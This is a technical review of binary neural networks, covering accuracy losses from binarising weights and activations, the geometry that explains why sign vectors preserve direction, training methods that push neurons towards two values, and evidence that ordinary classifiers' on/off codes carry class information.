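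*BWLA* (2026) provides similar evidence from newer models. With binary weights and 16-bit activations, its instruction-tuned models kept about 75% of full-precision performance. Quantising the activations as well preserved about 94% of that, or roughly 70% of the original. Its comparisons include 6-bit activations, which have 64 levels. *LBLLM* (2026) combines 1-bit weights with 4-bit activations, and *All for 1-Bit* (2026) doesn't compress the activations. None of these settings restricts a neuron to two values, so the accuracy loss from doing that in a large language model could be considerably larger.

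Binary weights seem to do less harm as models grow. *Binary Neural Networks for Large Language Model* (2025), a survey, reports that the gap between ordinary LLaMA models and BitNet b1.58, which uses low-bit weights, narrows as size rises from 700 million to 7 billion parameters. In *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights*, Bonin (2026) trained much smaller transformers on Shakespeare with continuous activations. Binary weights raised the loss from 1.727 to 1.971 at a width of 128, from 1.569 to 1.712 at 256, and from 1.570 to only 1.576 at 512. However, the widest ordinary network did no better than the middle one, so the small corpus or short training may explain part of the narrowing. Bonin's other runs use binary activations, but only in one hidden layer of each block, and the attention calculations stay continuous.

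### Why so much survives

A sign retains very little about a single number, so it is surprising that binary networks work as well as they do. Anderson and Berg (2017), in *The High-Dimensional Geometry of Binary Neural Networks*, explain this by looking at whole vectors. Take a vector v of n numbers drawn from a bell curve around zero, and replace each number with its sign. The cosine of the angle between the old and new vectors is

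(|v₁| + … + |vₙ|) / (√n · ‖v‖),

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. As n grows, this approaches √(2/π), or about 0.80, which corresponds to an angle of 37°.

This is a small angle in a space with many dimensions, where two random vectors are almost always close to perpendicular. In n dimensions, the cosine between them averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. A filter in the second layer of Anderson and Berg's network has 1,152 weights, so the standard deviation is about 0.03, and a cosine of 0.80 is about 27 standard deviations above the mean for random vectors.

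They trained this network on CIFAR-10 using the 2016 algorithm, then calculated each layer's dot products once with the binary weights and once with the stored continuous copies. The two sets were highly correlated in every convolutional layer except the first, where the correlation was weaker. Binarising the activations also left the next layer's dot products largely unchanged except in scale.

When Anderson and Berg replaced the binary weights in all the convolutional layers with the continuous copies, accuracy dropped by only 3%, and the first layer accounted for the entire drop. They could not measure the cost of binary activations in the same way, because removing the sign function from the activations also removes the network's main nonlinearity, which itself lowers accuracy substantially.

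### Why the first layer is different

Anderson and Berg tested whether the sums agree simply because the binary and continuous weight vectors point in similar directions. They randomly permuted the activations, which keeps their overall distribution but destroys the relationships between them. The correlation between the two sets of sums should then equal the cosine of the angle between the weight vectors. In the later layers, permuting the activations lowered the correlation substantially. Real activations must therefore vary mainly in directions for which the binary and continuous weights give similar sums, which makes binarisation less harmful than one would expect from the angle alone.

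In the first layer, the permutation raised the correlation. Real images vary mainly in directions where the binary and continuous weights disagree. The input to a first-layer filter is a patch of three by three pixels in three colours, or 27 numbers, but neighbouring pixels are so similar that three directions capture 90% of the variation. The two most important directions are patches of uniform colour.

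A filter with weights 0.9, −0.3, −0.3 and −0.3 shows how this causes trouble. The weights add up to zero, so the filter ignores overall brightness and responds only to contrast. Binarising them gives +1, −1, −1 and −1, which add up to −2. A uniformly bright patch now produces a strong response, although the angle between the two weight vectors is only 30°.

Anderson and Berg recommend continuous weights in the first layer. They also suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, rotating the data before taking signs and rotating it back afterwards, so that the main directions of variation no longer line up with the coordinates. Their experiments covered only CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and they expected the first layer to matter more on larger images such as those in ImageNet.

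The 37° result also depends on the numbers roughly following a bell curve. For a vector with 999 entries of magnitude 1 and one of magnitude 100, the same formula gives a cosine of about 0.33 and an angle of 71°, because taking signs gives the outlier no more influence than any other entry. This may help explain why language model activations with large outliers are so hard to binarise.

### How much of the loss comes from training

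Some of the accuracy loss comes from poor training rather than from the bits holding too little information. De Putter and Corporaal measured this by testing one change at a time, running each setting five times. Their unmodified binary ResNet-20 reached at most 83.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.7% without binarisation. On CIFAR-100, a binary ResNet-18 reached 69.8%, compared with 78.2% without binarisation.

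Changing only the slope that the STE substitutes for the activations' true gradient raised accuracy by up to three points. A wider clipping range, from −2 to +2, was among the best choices. Dividing the pre-activations by their standard deviation before binarising them added about two points. Neither change affects which functions the finished network can represent, so a sizeable part of the original accuracy gap came from training failing to find good weights. Changing the slope for the binary weights did not improve accuracy much, which suggests that the activations cause more of the training difficulty than the weights do.

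Training first with binary activations and ordinary weights, then binarising the weights, raised accuracy by at most half a point. De Putter and Corporaal observed that the first stage converged faster than training with both weights and activations binary.

### More than two levels

Giving each neuron a few more activation levels recovers much of the lost accuracy. The clearest evidence comes from Yin and colleagues' ResNet-20, because its weights were not quantised. Ordinary ResNet-20s in the other studies scored between 91.7% and 92.7% on CIFAR-10. Yin and colleagues' best results were about three or four percentage points lower with four activation levels, and about 0.5 to 1.5 points lower with sixteen.

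The pattern on ImageNet is similar, although the available AlexNet studies vary the precision of the weights and activations together. Accuracy was 44.2% with 1 bit for both (XNOR-Net), 51.5% with 4 bits and 53.0% with 8 bits, against 55.9% for the ordinary network. Going from 1 bit to 4 therefore recovered a little over 60% of the loss, but this is only a rough estimate because the networks come from different studies with different training.

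Gupta and colleagues tested BiTE, a design that compares each pre-activation with several learned thresholds and sends each result to the next layer as a separate bit. With K thresholds, a neuron has K + 1 levels. If the thresholds are −1 and +1, a pre-activation of 0.3 gives the bits +1 and −1, because it exceeds the first threshold but not the second. The next layer can give each bit its own weight.

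They kept the number of bits per layer fixed, so more thresholds meant fewer neurons. The results for VGG-16, an image network, on CIFAR-10 were:

| Levels per neuron | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.2 million | 90.00% |
| 5 | 4.6 million | 88.94% |
| 9 | 2.3 million | 85.32% |

A conventional two-level network with about 4.6 million parameters scored 85.93%, three points lower than the five-level version of the same size. But the five-level network passes roughly twice as many bits between layers, because each neuron's weights are shared by four output bits. Accuracy falls at nine levels, which suggests that more levels can't make up for having fewer neurons, although the number of parameters also falls.

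In the transformer version, BiTE raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 74.60% to 75.83%. Averaging the two threshold bits, which stops the next layer from weighing them separately, gave 75.33%. But both variants also pass a clipped, continuous copy of each pre-activation to the next layer, so the gain over the original network doesn't isolate the effect of a third level. On ImageNet, the best variant scored 60.02% against 59.95%, a negligible difference with only one run each.

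"Four binary channels" can also mean an ordinary 4-bit number. Song and colleagues write each activation as a sum of four bits worth 8, 4, 2 and 1 units, so 11 becomes 1011. This keeps the arithmetic binary, but each neuron still has 16 levels. The bits are also harder to interpret individually than BiTE's, because the last bit switches at every level as the pre-activation rises, while a BiTE bit switches only once.

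### What each repair lets through

The other common ways to recover the lost accuracy change the network's structure. They differ in how much they recover and in whether the next layer still receives only binary inputs.

| Repair | Measured effect | Do continuous values pass between layers? |
|---|---|---|
| Wider layers | From 85.93% to 90.60% on CIFAR-10 with four times the parameters (Gupta and colleagues) | No, but the code is longer |
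| A shortcut around every convolution | +1.4 points on CIFAR-10, +3.5 on CIFAR-100 (de Putter and Corporaal) | Yes |
| Scaling factors | Negligible (de Putter and Corporaal) | No, if they are fixed after training |
| Learned thresholds | No improvement (de Putter and Corporaal) | No |
| Full-precision first-layer weights | About 0.5 to 1 point on SVHN (earlier work cited by Anderson and Berg) | No, if the layer's outputs are binary |

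A shortcut, or residual connection, adds a layer's input to its output. Suppose two pre-activations are 0.3 and 2.5. The sign function turns both into +1, so the binary layer gives the same output for both, say −1. The shortcut adds the original values back, giving −0.7 and 1.5, which the next sign function maps to −1 and +1. ResNets already have a shortcut around every two convolutions, so even the "unmodified" binary ResNets above pass continuous values forward. The repair adds more shortcuts.

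Scaling factors are harmless by comparison. XNOR-Net multiplies each filter's binary weights by the average magnitude of the original weights, which minimises the squared difference between the scaled and original weights. For weights of 0.9, −0.3, 0.6 and −0.2, the factor is 0.5. Batch normalisation then rescales the sums, which is why de Putter and Corporaal found almost no benefit from these factors. A factor calculated from each input, however, would carry continuous information. Squeeze-and-excitation, another repair, multiplies each channel by such a factor.

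Learned thresholds only move a neuron's hyperplane, so the activations remain binary. They may add little because batch normalisation already shifts the threshold. For example, if a neuron's sums have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, and the learned scale and shift are 1 and −0.4, applying batch normalisation and taking the sign is equivalent to checking whether the sum is at least 12. Consistent with this, Gupta and colleagues found only a 0.2-point difference between learned and fixed thresholds, which is too small to be reliable over three runs. Some designs calculate the threshold from the current input. Their outputs are still bits, but the condition for each bit is no longer a fixed hyperplane.

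The first layer can use full-precision weights and still produce binary activations, as long as a sign function follows it. The last layer can also use full-precision weights to combine bits into the final scores, since this leaves the hidden activations binary. But if a shortcut carries the first layer's continuous outputs around the sign function, later layers receive values that aren't binary.

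Removing every high-precision operation can greatly reduce accuracy. De Putter and Corporaal cite BoolNet, a 2021 design that did this. It used about one-sixth of the energy but lost 17 points of accuracy.

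## What makes neurons polarise towards two values, and does it help?

Binarising a neuron does little harm if its outputs already lie close to two values. Several training methods therefore start with a smooth activation function, gradually push the outputs towards two values during training, and switch to a hard step only at the end. Neurons also polarise in some networks that have no step function. The choice of polarisation measure matters because neurons with similar-looking output histograms can behave very differently.

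### Clustered, stuck or splitting the classes

A neuron is polarised, in the strict sense, when its outputs cluster near two values. For functions such as tanh, whose outputs lie between −1 and +1, *Tanh Works Better With Asymmetry* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2023) measures saturation, which is the average absolute output. Outputs that cover the range evenly score 0.5, and outputs at the limits score 1. Saturation doesn't distinguish a neuron that always outputs 0.95 from one that outputs 0.95 half the time and −0.95 the other half. To check for two clusters, *Latent Point Collapse on a Low Dimensional Embedding* (Sbailò and Ghiringhelli, 2025) fits two bell curves to each neuron's outputs and divides the distance between the peaks by the curves' average standard deviation.

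A neuron can also be stuck, meaning that it is in the same state for nearly every input. Its bit then tells the later layers very little. Entropy measures how much the bit can tell them. For a firing rate p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A neuron with a firing rate of 0.5 carries 1 bit, compared with 0.29 bits at a rate of 0.95 and 0.08 bits at 0.99. Kim and colleagues instead use skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is. For a neuron with exactly two output values, skewness depends only on the firing rate, and is 0 at a rate of 0.5 and about −4.1 at 0.95.

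To tell whether the neuron's state has anything to do with the task, we also need its firing rate within each class. The mutual information is the overall entropy minus the average entropy within the classes, and it measures how many bits of information the neuron's state gives about the class. The table shows these measures for five made-up neurons in a network that sorts images into ten equally common classes.

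| Neuron's behaviour | Saturation | Firing rate | Entropy (bits) | Information about the class (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At ±1; on for every image in five classes | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| At ±1; on for half the images in each class | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| At ±1; on for 99% of the images in each class | 1 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0 |
| At ±1; on for every image in one class only | 1 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
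| Evenly spread from −1 to +1; positive for five classes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The first four neurons are fully saturated, but only two of them help tell the classes apart. The last neuron isn't polarised at all, yet its sign splits the classes perfectly. A neuron with low entropy can also be useful. With 1,000 classes, a neuron that is on for exactly one of them identifies that class without error, but its entropy is only 0.01 bits.

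### Sharpening a smooth function into a step

The most direct way to polarise a neuron is to make its activation function steeper during training. *Self-Binarizing Networks* (Lahoud, Achanta and colleagues, 2019) uses tanh(νz), where z is the pre-activation and ν is a scale factor that gradually increases. As ν grows, tanh(νz) approaches the sign function. The slope of tanh(νz) is ν(1 − tanh²(νz)), so backpropagation can use the true slope of the forward-pass function, whereas the STE uses a substitute.

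| ν | Output at z = 0.2 | Slope at z = 0.2 | Slope at z = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 2.10 | 4.99 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.03 | 19.2 |

For an input with a pre-activation of 0.2, sharpening at first makes the neuron more responsive to training, since the slope doubles between ν = 1 and ν = 5. By ν = 20, the output is almost 1 and the slope is close to zero, so the neuron almost stops learning from that input and passes very little gradient to earlier layers. Only inputs very close to the neuron's boundary still affect training. Lahoud and colleagues raise ν to 1,000, where the slope is below 0.2 for every pre-activation more than 0.005 from zero.

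Multiplying a neuron's weights and bias by 5 has the same effect as raising ν from 1 to 5. A network with tanh neurons can therefore polarise without any schedule if its weights grow during training.

Lahoud and colleagues treat the weights in the same way, computing each one as tanh(νP) from an unrestricted parameter P. After training, they replace both functions with the sign function. They replaced the STE with gradual sharpening in existing binary networks and compared the accuracy.

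| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 algorithm with STE | 84.06% | 51.58% | 29.94% |
| Same, with sharpening | 84.61% | 54.06% | 30.97% |
| XNOR-Net with STE | 86.16% | 51.91% | 37.84% |
| Same, with sharpening | 86.91% | 53.84% | 39.44% |
| No binarisation | 86.55% | 60.67% | 55.07% |

Sharpening did better every time, but only by 0.5 to 2.5 points. Most of the gap to the ordinary network on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet remained. The XNOR-Net score on ImageNet is well below the 44.2% in the previous section, so these figures are useful mainly for comparison with each other. Since the weights changed along with the activations, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the activations.

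Severa, Vineyard and colleagues (2018) at Sandia National Laboratories designed *Whetstone* for neuromorphic chips, low-power processors whose units either send a spike or send nothing. The method leaves the weights continuous. Its activation function is 0 below a lower limit, 1 above an upper limit, and a straight line in between. The limits start at 0 and 1 and move towards 0.5. A pre-activation of 0.6 initially gives an output of 0.6 and a slope of 1. When the limits reach 0.3 and 0.7, the output is 0.75 and the slope is 2.5. At 0.45 and 0.55, the output is 1 and the slope is 0.

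Whereas Lahoud and colleagues sharpen all the layers together, Severa and colleagues sharpen one at a time, starting with the one nearest the input. They found this order more stable than the reverse, probably because sharpening the top layers first weakens the gradients for the layers below. An automatic controller pauses the sharpening if the training loss rises too much and resumes it when the loss stops improving. The results still depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam, a popular choice, sometimes worked well and sometimes failed completely, while two alternatives were reliable. Without batch normalisation, accuracy could collapse while the first layer was still being sharpened.

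The method lowered accuracy from 99.05% to 98.15% for a small convolutional network on MNIST, and from 87.26% to 83.11% for a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. Much of the ResNet's drop occurred while its last stages were being sharpened, but Severa and colleagues had not adapted the method to its shortcut connections.

Sharpening also left some neurons stuck. In the output layer, a neuron that never fired made the network miss an entire class, which lowered accuracy on MNIST by about ten percentage points. With two output neurons per class, one run in 30 still lost a class, and with four, none did. In the first hidden layer of one network, most neurons ended up either on most of the time or never on, while firing rates in the deeper layers changed little. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, rose by about 10% across the neurons, so activity became more concentrated in a smaller group.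 The first layer scored well on clustering, but many of its bits must have carried little information.

### The adjustable-rectifier study

Wu, Lin and Tang (2015), in *Adjustable Bounded Rectifiers*, let training decide how steep each neuron should be. Their activation function is

f(z) = min(max(kz + 0.5, 0), 1),

where all the neurons in a channel share a learned slope k. At k = 1 the output rises from 0 to 1 as z goes from −0.5 to 0.5. At k = 10 the same rise takes place between −0.05 and 0.05. Outside this range the gradient is zero, so a neuron that has reached 0 or 1 tends to stay there.

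They added −log|k| to the loss to favour steep slopes. Raising k from 1 to 10 lowers this term by 2.3, but lowering it by another 2.3 requires a k of 100. The pressure therefore never disappears, but it weakens as the slope grows, which keeps training stable. They also tried 1/|k| and 1/k², but neither worked better. Penalising the entropy of each neuron's output, treated as a probability, also generally worked but was hard to balance between layers.

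Training had two phases. In the first, the slope term had a small weight, so training mainly improved accuracy. The network matched the original's accuracy while 70% to 90% of its representation became binary. In the second, a much larger weight pushed the remaining outputs to 0 or 1. Wu and colleagues then replaced the activation function with a step function. The table compares this method with converting an ordinary network's ReLU outputs directly to bits.

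| Network | Last hidden layer: MNIST | Last hidden layer: CIFAR-10 | Last hidden layer: ImageNet | All hidden layers: CIFAR-10 | All hidden layers: ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReLU | 99.11% | 75.40% | 56.66% | 75.40% | 55.10% |
| ReLU reduced to bits | 95.38% | 38.04% | 53.67% | 18.15% | 0.1% |
| ReLU bits, later weights retrained | 98.37% | 62.39% | 54.06% | 45.48% | – |
| Adjustable rectifier as bits | 99.22% | 75.76% | 56.13% | 72.14% | 43.33% |
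| Same, twice as many channels | – | – | – | 75.71% | 49.51% |

The retrained networks are the fairer comparison, because turning every positive ReLU output into 1 also changes the scale of the classifier's inputs. On CIFAR-10, training towards binary activations still beat retraining afterwards by 13 points when only the last hidden layer was binary. On ImageNet the advantage was about two points. Polarisation during training therefore helped networks that would later be made binary, and it removed almost all of the accuracy loss from making the last hidden layer binary.

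Binarising every layer was much harder and reduced accuracy on ImageNet by about 12 points. To find the source of the loss, Wu and colleagues trained a series of AlexNets, binarising more layers each time, from the last hidden layer backwards. Binarising the second and third convolutional layers and the last hidden layer did not reduce accuracy. The noticeable losses came from among the other four layers (the first, fourth and fifth convolutional layers and the first fully connected layer). Wu and colleagues suggested that widening only the first and fifth convolutional layers might be enough, but did not test this. A loss from the first layer would fit what Anderson and Berg later found.

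Doubling the number of channels throughout raised the binary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy slightly above that of the ordinary network at the original width. But the wider network reached 78.05% before it was made binary, so binarising it still lowered accuracy by more than two points. On ImageNet, binarising the wider network lowered accuracy by about eight points.

Mild polarisation also seemed to reduce overfitting. When Wu and colleagues trained for longer with only a small weight on the slope term, CIFAR-10 accuracy rose to 80.48%, five points above the ordinary network, which began to overfit. The outputs weren't fully binary, though, and the bounded activation function may account for part of the gain.

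The study also examined whether the polarised neurons split the classes. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and each of the 4,096 neurons in the last hidden layer, Wu and colleagues calculated how often the class's images turned the neuron on. Some neurons have "positive classes", whose images always turn the neuron on, and "negative classes", whose images never do. A single bit from such a neuron separates these two groups perfectly, but is less informative about the classes in between. One neuron separated animals from man-made objects, and another separated dogs from birds, fish and reptiles. Other neurons split the classes just as sharply with no obvious theme. These examples show that training can produce class-splitting neurons, but Wu and colleagues do not count them, so the study does not establish how common they are.

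Overall, 42% of the bits in this layer were on, whereas the ReLU outputs of an ordinary AlexNet are mostly zero. In the class matrix, at least some neurons are always on for one class and never on for another, so the average does not come simply from 42% of the neurons being always on and the rest always off.

### Two values without a step

All these methods end with a step function. Sbailò and Ghiringhelli obtained two-valued neurons from a layer with no activation function at all, whose outputs could be any number. They placed this linear layer just before the classifier and added the squared length of its output vector to the loss:

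L = cross-entropy + γ‖z‖².

Here z is the list of the layer's outputs and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, falls as the network gives the right answer a higher probability. It pushes the outputs away from zero, but the push weakens as that probability nears 1. The penalty pulls them back with a force proportional to their distance from zero. The two forces balance at a certain distance, and as γ grows, all the images in a class end up at nearly the same point. Sbailò and Ghiringhelli call this latent point collapse. They started γ at 0.01 and raised it by 5% after each pass over the data until it reached a million, which takes about 380 of the 800 passes.

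With the penalty, each neuron in the layer took approximately two values, one on each side of zero. In the two-bell-curve fits for a 64-neuron layer on CIFAR-10, the peaks were on average 19.8 standard deviations apart, compared with 2.2 for the same layer without the penalty. For a 128-neuron layer on CIFAR-100, the averages were 31.8 with the penalty and 1.3 without it. Across the five CIFAR-10 runs with the penalty, the least polarised neuron had peaks 11.5 standard deviations apart. These results are very strong evidence of clustering, at least on the training images used for the fits.

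These neurons also split the classes, since nearly all the images in a class fall at the same peak. The layer keeps very little information except the class. If ten classes collapse to ten points, the 64 bits can form only ten codes, which carry at most 3.3 bits of information. Many of the neurons must therefore repeat or combine the outputs of others.

Sbailò and Ghiringhelli do not claim to know why neurons settle on two values, but they suggest that as the available space shrinks, the safest arrangement for the network is to put the classes as far apart as possible along each neuron's axis. Distance alone cannot explain the two values, though. Suppose two neurons represent four classes as (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), so that each neuron takes two values. Rotating this square by 45 degrees moves the classes to about (1.41, 0), (0, 1.41), (−1.41, 0) and (0, −1.41), so each neuron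 takes three values. The rotation preserves lengths and distances, and rotating the classifier's weights to match keeps the loss the same. Something else must favour the arrangement in which each neuron takes two values. One candidate is the optimiser, AdamW, which scales the update for each weight separately and so treats the neurons' axes differently from other directions. Sbailò and Ghiringhelli did not compare it with other optimisers.

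The theoretical analysis in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks* (van Meegen and Sompolinsky, 2024) fits this reading. It considers all the weight settings of very wide networks that fit the training data, with small weights more probable, rather than following one training run. In the linear networks, where nothing in the setup favours particular axes, neurons do not become binary, and each responds to every class with varying strength. With a sigmoid, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, large groups of neurons share the same on/off pattern, for example on for two classes and off for a third. With ReLU, only a few neurons develop such patterns. A bounded activation function can therefore be enough to produce class-splitting neurons, without a sharpening schedule or a penalty on the outputs.

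The collapsed networks were slightly more accurate than the same networks without the penalty, scoring 94.98% compared with 94.54% on CIFAR-10, and 77.96% compared with 76.79% on CIFAR-100. Sbailò and Ghiringhelli chose the learning rate for each method by its accuracy on the test images, so such small differences deserve some caution.

The apparent gain in robustness was much larger. On CIFAR-10, the smallest change to an image that DeepFool found to alter the prediction was about 45 times larger with the penalty than without it. But DeepFool searches by following the network's gradients, which may be too small to guide it when the outputs barely move within a class, so an attack that doesn't use gradients would be a useful check. The experiment also can't separate the effect of having two values from the effect of pulling each class together.

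### Is saturation harmful?

For years, researchers mostly tried to prevent saturation. In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) trained networks with up to five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each and recorded the neurons' outputs. With sigmoid neurons, the last hidden layer quickly moved to outputs near 0, where the function is almost flat. A network with five hidden layers never left this region, while one with four slowly left it after about 100 training epochs but still reached a worse solution than networks using tanh.

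Their explanation is that the early layers start with random weights, so their outputs are useless to the classifier at first. Training reduces the loss by pushing the last hidden layer's outputs towards zero, so that the classifier can ignore them. Tanh is steepest at zero, so learning can continue. When a sigmoid's output is near zero, almost no gradient gets through, so the early layers cannot become more useful. The sigmoid neurons were therefore stuck near zero rather than polarised towards two values. Glorot and Bengio's tanh networks also saturated, one layer after another from the input upwards, and their neurons' outputs ended up concentrated near −1, 0 and +1.

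Saturation harmed the sigmoid networks because it occurred before the early layers had learned anything. The later methods avoid this: Wu and colleagues began with a weak slope term, Severa and colleagues trained normally before sharpening, and Sbailò and Ghiringhelli started with a tiny penalty. Timing is therefore a plausible explanation for the different results, though none of these studies isolates its effect.

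Two-valued activations may not be a good target during training. *Approximating Binarization in Neural Networks* (2019) studies image compression, where a network must turn each picture into a list of bits. Keeping activations far from the two binary values during training gave better results at test time, even though it made the eventual rounding error larger. A possible reason is that a neuron away from its limits can still learn, because its slope is larger there, as in the tanh example. A method that polarises neurons early loses little in the final conversion, but the network it converts may be worse.

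Kim and colleagues nevertheless found a case where accuracy was better with more saturation. Networks usually apply batch normalisation before the activation function, but when they put it after tanh, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 69.5% to 74.11%. In the new order, saturation was above 0.7 in almost half the layers, compared with less than 0.5 in every layer of the usual design.

Within a single channel, most outputs were near only one of the two limits, −1 or +1. The layer as a whole looked polarised, with a roughly symmetric distribution and many outputs near each limit, largely because it combined channels whose outputs were mostly near opposite limits. Each channel was closer to being stuck near one value than to switching between two, so this result is not evidence that two-valued neurons improve accuracy.

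Saturating mostly on one side could help because batch normalisation then moves the common value close to zero and the rare value far from it. For example, if a neuron outputs 0.98 for 95% of inputs and −0.98 for the rest, batch normalisation turns these values into about 0.23 and −4.36, ignoring the learned scale and shift. This resembles a ReLU neuron, which outputs zero for many inputs and is active for a few. Kim and colleagues also built this asymmetry into the activation function by using tanh(z − 1) + 0.76. With the usual order of layers, a 16-layer network scored 73.87% on CIFAR-100 with this function, 64.95% with ordinary tanh and 73.68% with ReLU.

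They also varied the asymmetry without changing the order of the layers. Weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, normally keeps the learned shift in batch normalisation small, so the inputs to tanh stay centred. Removing weight decay from the batch-normalisation parameters raised the average skewness from 0.25 to 0.72 and accuracy from 69.5% to 72.22%. Gradually restoring it for the shift lowered both again. This is good evidence that asymmetry helps tanh networks, although changing the weight decay may also affect training in other ways. All these networks used continuous outputs, so the experiments did not test whether asymmetry would still help with binary outputs.

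### Does it matter whether "off" is 0 or −1?

The idea that a neuron's usual state is silent is also relevant to the choice of the two values. Most binary networks use −1 and +1, but Wang, He and colleagues (2020), in *Sparsity-Inducing Binarized Neural Networks*, used 0 and +1 so that an off neuron contributes nothing to the next layer's sums.

Whether a neuron's two values are 0/1 or −1/+1 makes no difference in a finished network, because the next layer's thresholds can compensate, even if the weights are binary. The choice matters during training because the gradient for a weight is proportional to the input it multiplies. An input of 0 leaves the weight unchanged for that example, while an input of −1 changes it by as much as +1 would, in the opposite direction. If a neuron is stuck off, its outgoing weights therefore get no gradient under 0/1 coding, but under −1/+1 coding its output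 is a constant that the next layer can learn to use. Sparse firing also limits the information a neuron can carry, to at most 0.72 bits if it is on for 20% of inputs.

Wang and colleagues reported 50.5% accuracy on ImageNet for a binary AlexNet and 59.7% for ResNet-18, which they described as the best results at the time. XNOR-Net, which uses −1 and +1, had scored 44.2% with AlexNet. But Wang and colleagues also added trainable thresholds to the gradient calculation, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from 0/1 coding alone.

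## Do ordinary networks already compute with binary decisions?

In deep, wide image classifiers, the on/off states of the last hidden layer carry nearly all the information needed to classify an image, even though the neurons weren't designed to be binary. It is much less clear whether earlier layers can work without magnitudes, because the most striking experiment restores the correct signs at every layer. For language models, the evidence comes from one small model.

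### Replacing one trained layer with bits

Blot, Robert and colleagues (2018), in *SHADE*, proposed a training penalty that assumes one bit holds most of what a neuron reveals about the class. To check this assumption, they took four ReLU networks trained on CIFAR-10 and replaced the activation function in a single hidden layer with

h = m if z ≥ m, and h = 0 otherwise,

where m is the average of the neuron's positive pre-activations. If m is 2, pre-activations of 2.1 and 9 both give an output of 2. A pre-activation of 0.5, which ReLU would have passed on, gives 0. They then fine-tuned the layers above so that these could adapt to the new values.

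| Network | Unchanged | Late layer as bits | Middle layer as bits | First layer as bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 64.68% | 64.92% | 62.45% | 61.13% |
| AlexNet-like | 83.25% | 82.71% | 82.38% | 82.01% |
| Inception | 91.34% | 91.41% | 90.88% | 90.21% |
| ResNet | 93.24% | 92.67% | 92.09% | 91.99% |

Binarising a late layer reduced performance by at most 0.6 points. In all four networks, the drop was larger for layers closer to the input, so activation magnitudes seem to matter more in early layers.

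An ordinary network had lost 13 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 when Wu and colleagues converted the outputs of its last hidden layer to bits and retrained the later weights. They counted any positive output as on, while Blot and colleagues counted weak positive outputs as off. Blot and colleagues' higher threshold may explain part of the difference in results, although the networks and the retraining also differed.

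Because of the fine-tuning, this experiment shows only that later layers can learn to classify from one layer's bits. Before fine-tuning, those layers may have been using the magnitudes.

### Codes that become class-specific with depth

Davel, Theunissen and colleagues (2020), in *DNNs as Layers of Cooperating Classifiers*, left the trained networks unchanged and recorded each layer's binary code for every test image. They used fully connected ReLU networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. To measure how many different codes a class produces, they calculated a perplexity:

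P = e^H, with H = −Σ p ln p,

where p is the share of the class's images that have a given code. If 1,000 images all have different codes, the perplexity is 1,000. If they all share one code, it is 1. If 900 share one code and 100 share another, it is about 1.4.

In the first two layers, perplexity was close to 1,000, roughly the number of test images per class, so nearly every image had its own code. In the later layers of sufficiently deep and wide networks, it was close to 1. The drop happened over a few layers, and adding more layers did not spread it out.

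Each deep neuron was on for nearly all the images in some classes and for none in the others. The neurons were therefore not stuck, although a layer of stuck neurons would also have a perplexity of 1. The networks developed these class-splitting neurons without the penalty that produces latent point collapse.

Davel and colleagues relate this to how ReLU networks learn. The slope of ReLU is 1 when a neuron is on and 0 when it is off, so an image changes a neuron's incoming weights only if it turns that neuron on. Each neuron therefore learns from its own subset of the training images, those for which its bit is 1.

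They also tested how well the bits alone could classify images. For each neuron, they calculated the share of each class's training images that turn it on. Suppose one neuron is on for 90% of shirts and 20% of bags, and another is on for 30% of shirts and 60% of bags. If a new image turns on only the first, the score for "shirt" is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and the score for "bag" is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The classifier multiplies these probabilities over all the neurons in a layer and chooses the class with the highest score. A continuous version uses the estimated distribution of each neuron's pre-activations instead of the on/off probabilities.

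In later layers, a classifier that used only the bits was almost as accurate as one that used only the magnitudes, and both matched or slightly exceeded the network's own accuracy. In the first layer, a classifier that combined bits and magnitudes did better than either alone. The bits-only classifier did much worse in narrow networks.

Networks with sigmoid neurons gave similar results, though the continuous version did slightly better in deep layers. But batch normalisation, noise in the training data and some optimisers generally increased the number of codes per class. The near-perfect agreement within classes may therefore be much weaker in the networks engineers normally use.

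### Classifying images by their signs

Göring and colleagues studied a wider range of networks, training feedforward networks, ResNets and image transformers with ReLU, tanh, GELU or SiLU neurons. GELU and SiLU are smooth functions similar to ReLU, but they can output small negative values.

The nearest-neighbour classifier gives each image the most common class among the 15 training images whose last-layer codes are most similar to its own. For ResNets, it first divides each channel's feature map into four parts and records the majority sign in each.

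The main comparison covered 540 models: three architectures, four activation functions, three datasets, five training-set sizes and three random starts for each combination. The feedforward networks had six hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each. The sign classifier's accuracy was close to the full network's throughout, with no consistent difference between architectures or activation functions.

On CIFAR-10, the gap was large for shallow or narrow networks and fell below three percentage points once a network was both deep and wide enough. The trend may not be this regular, however. In a check on SVHN, an eight-layer network with 256 neurons per layer had a gap of 0.8 points when the classifier used 20 neighbours. Widening the layers to 1,024 neurons raised the gap to 4.8 points, and adding two more layers reduced it to 0.5.

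Göring and colleagues found that images in the same class were still widely scattered in most of the feedforward SiLU networks they checked on SVHN. Assigning each image to the class with the nearest average output gave at most about 70% accuracy, compared with about 80% for the networks. This is evidence against one possible explanation for the earlier result, that the images in each class have already collapsed to almost the same point, so any reasonable summary of the outputs would work.

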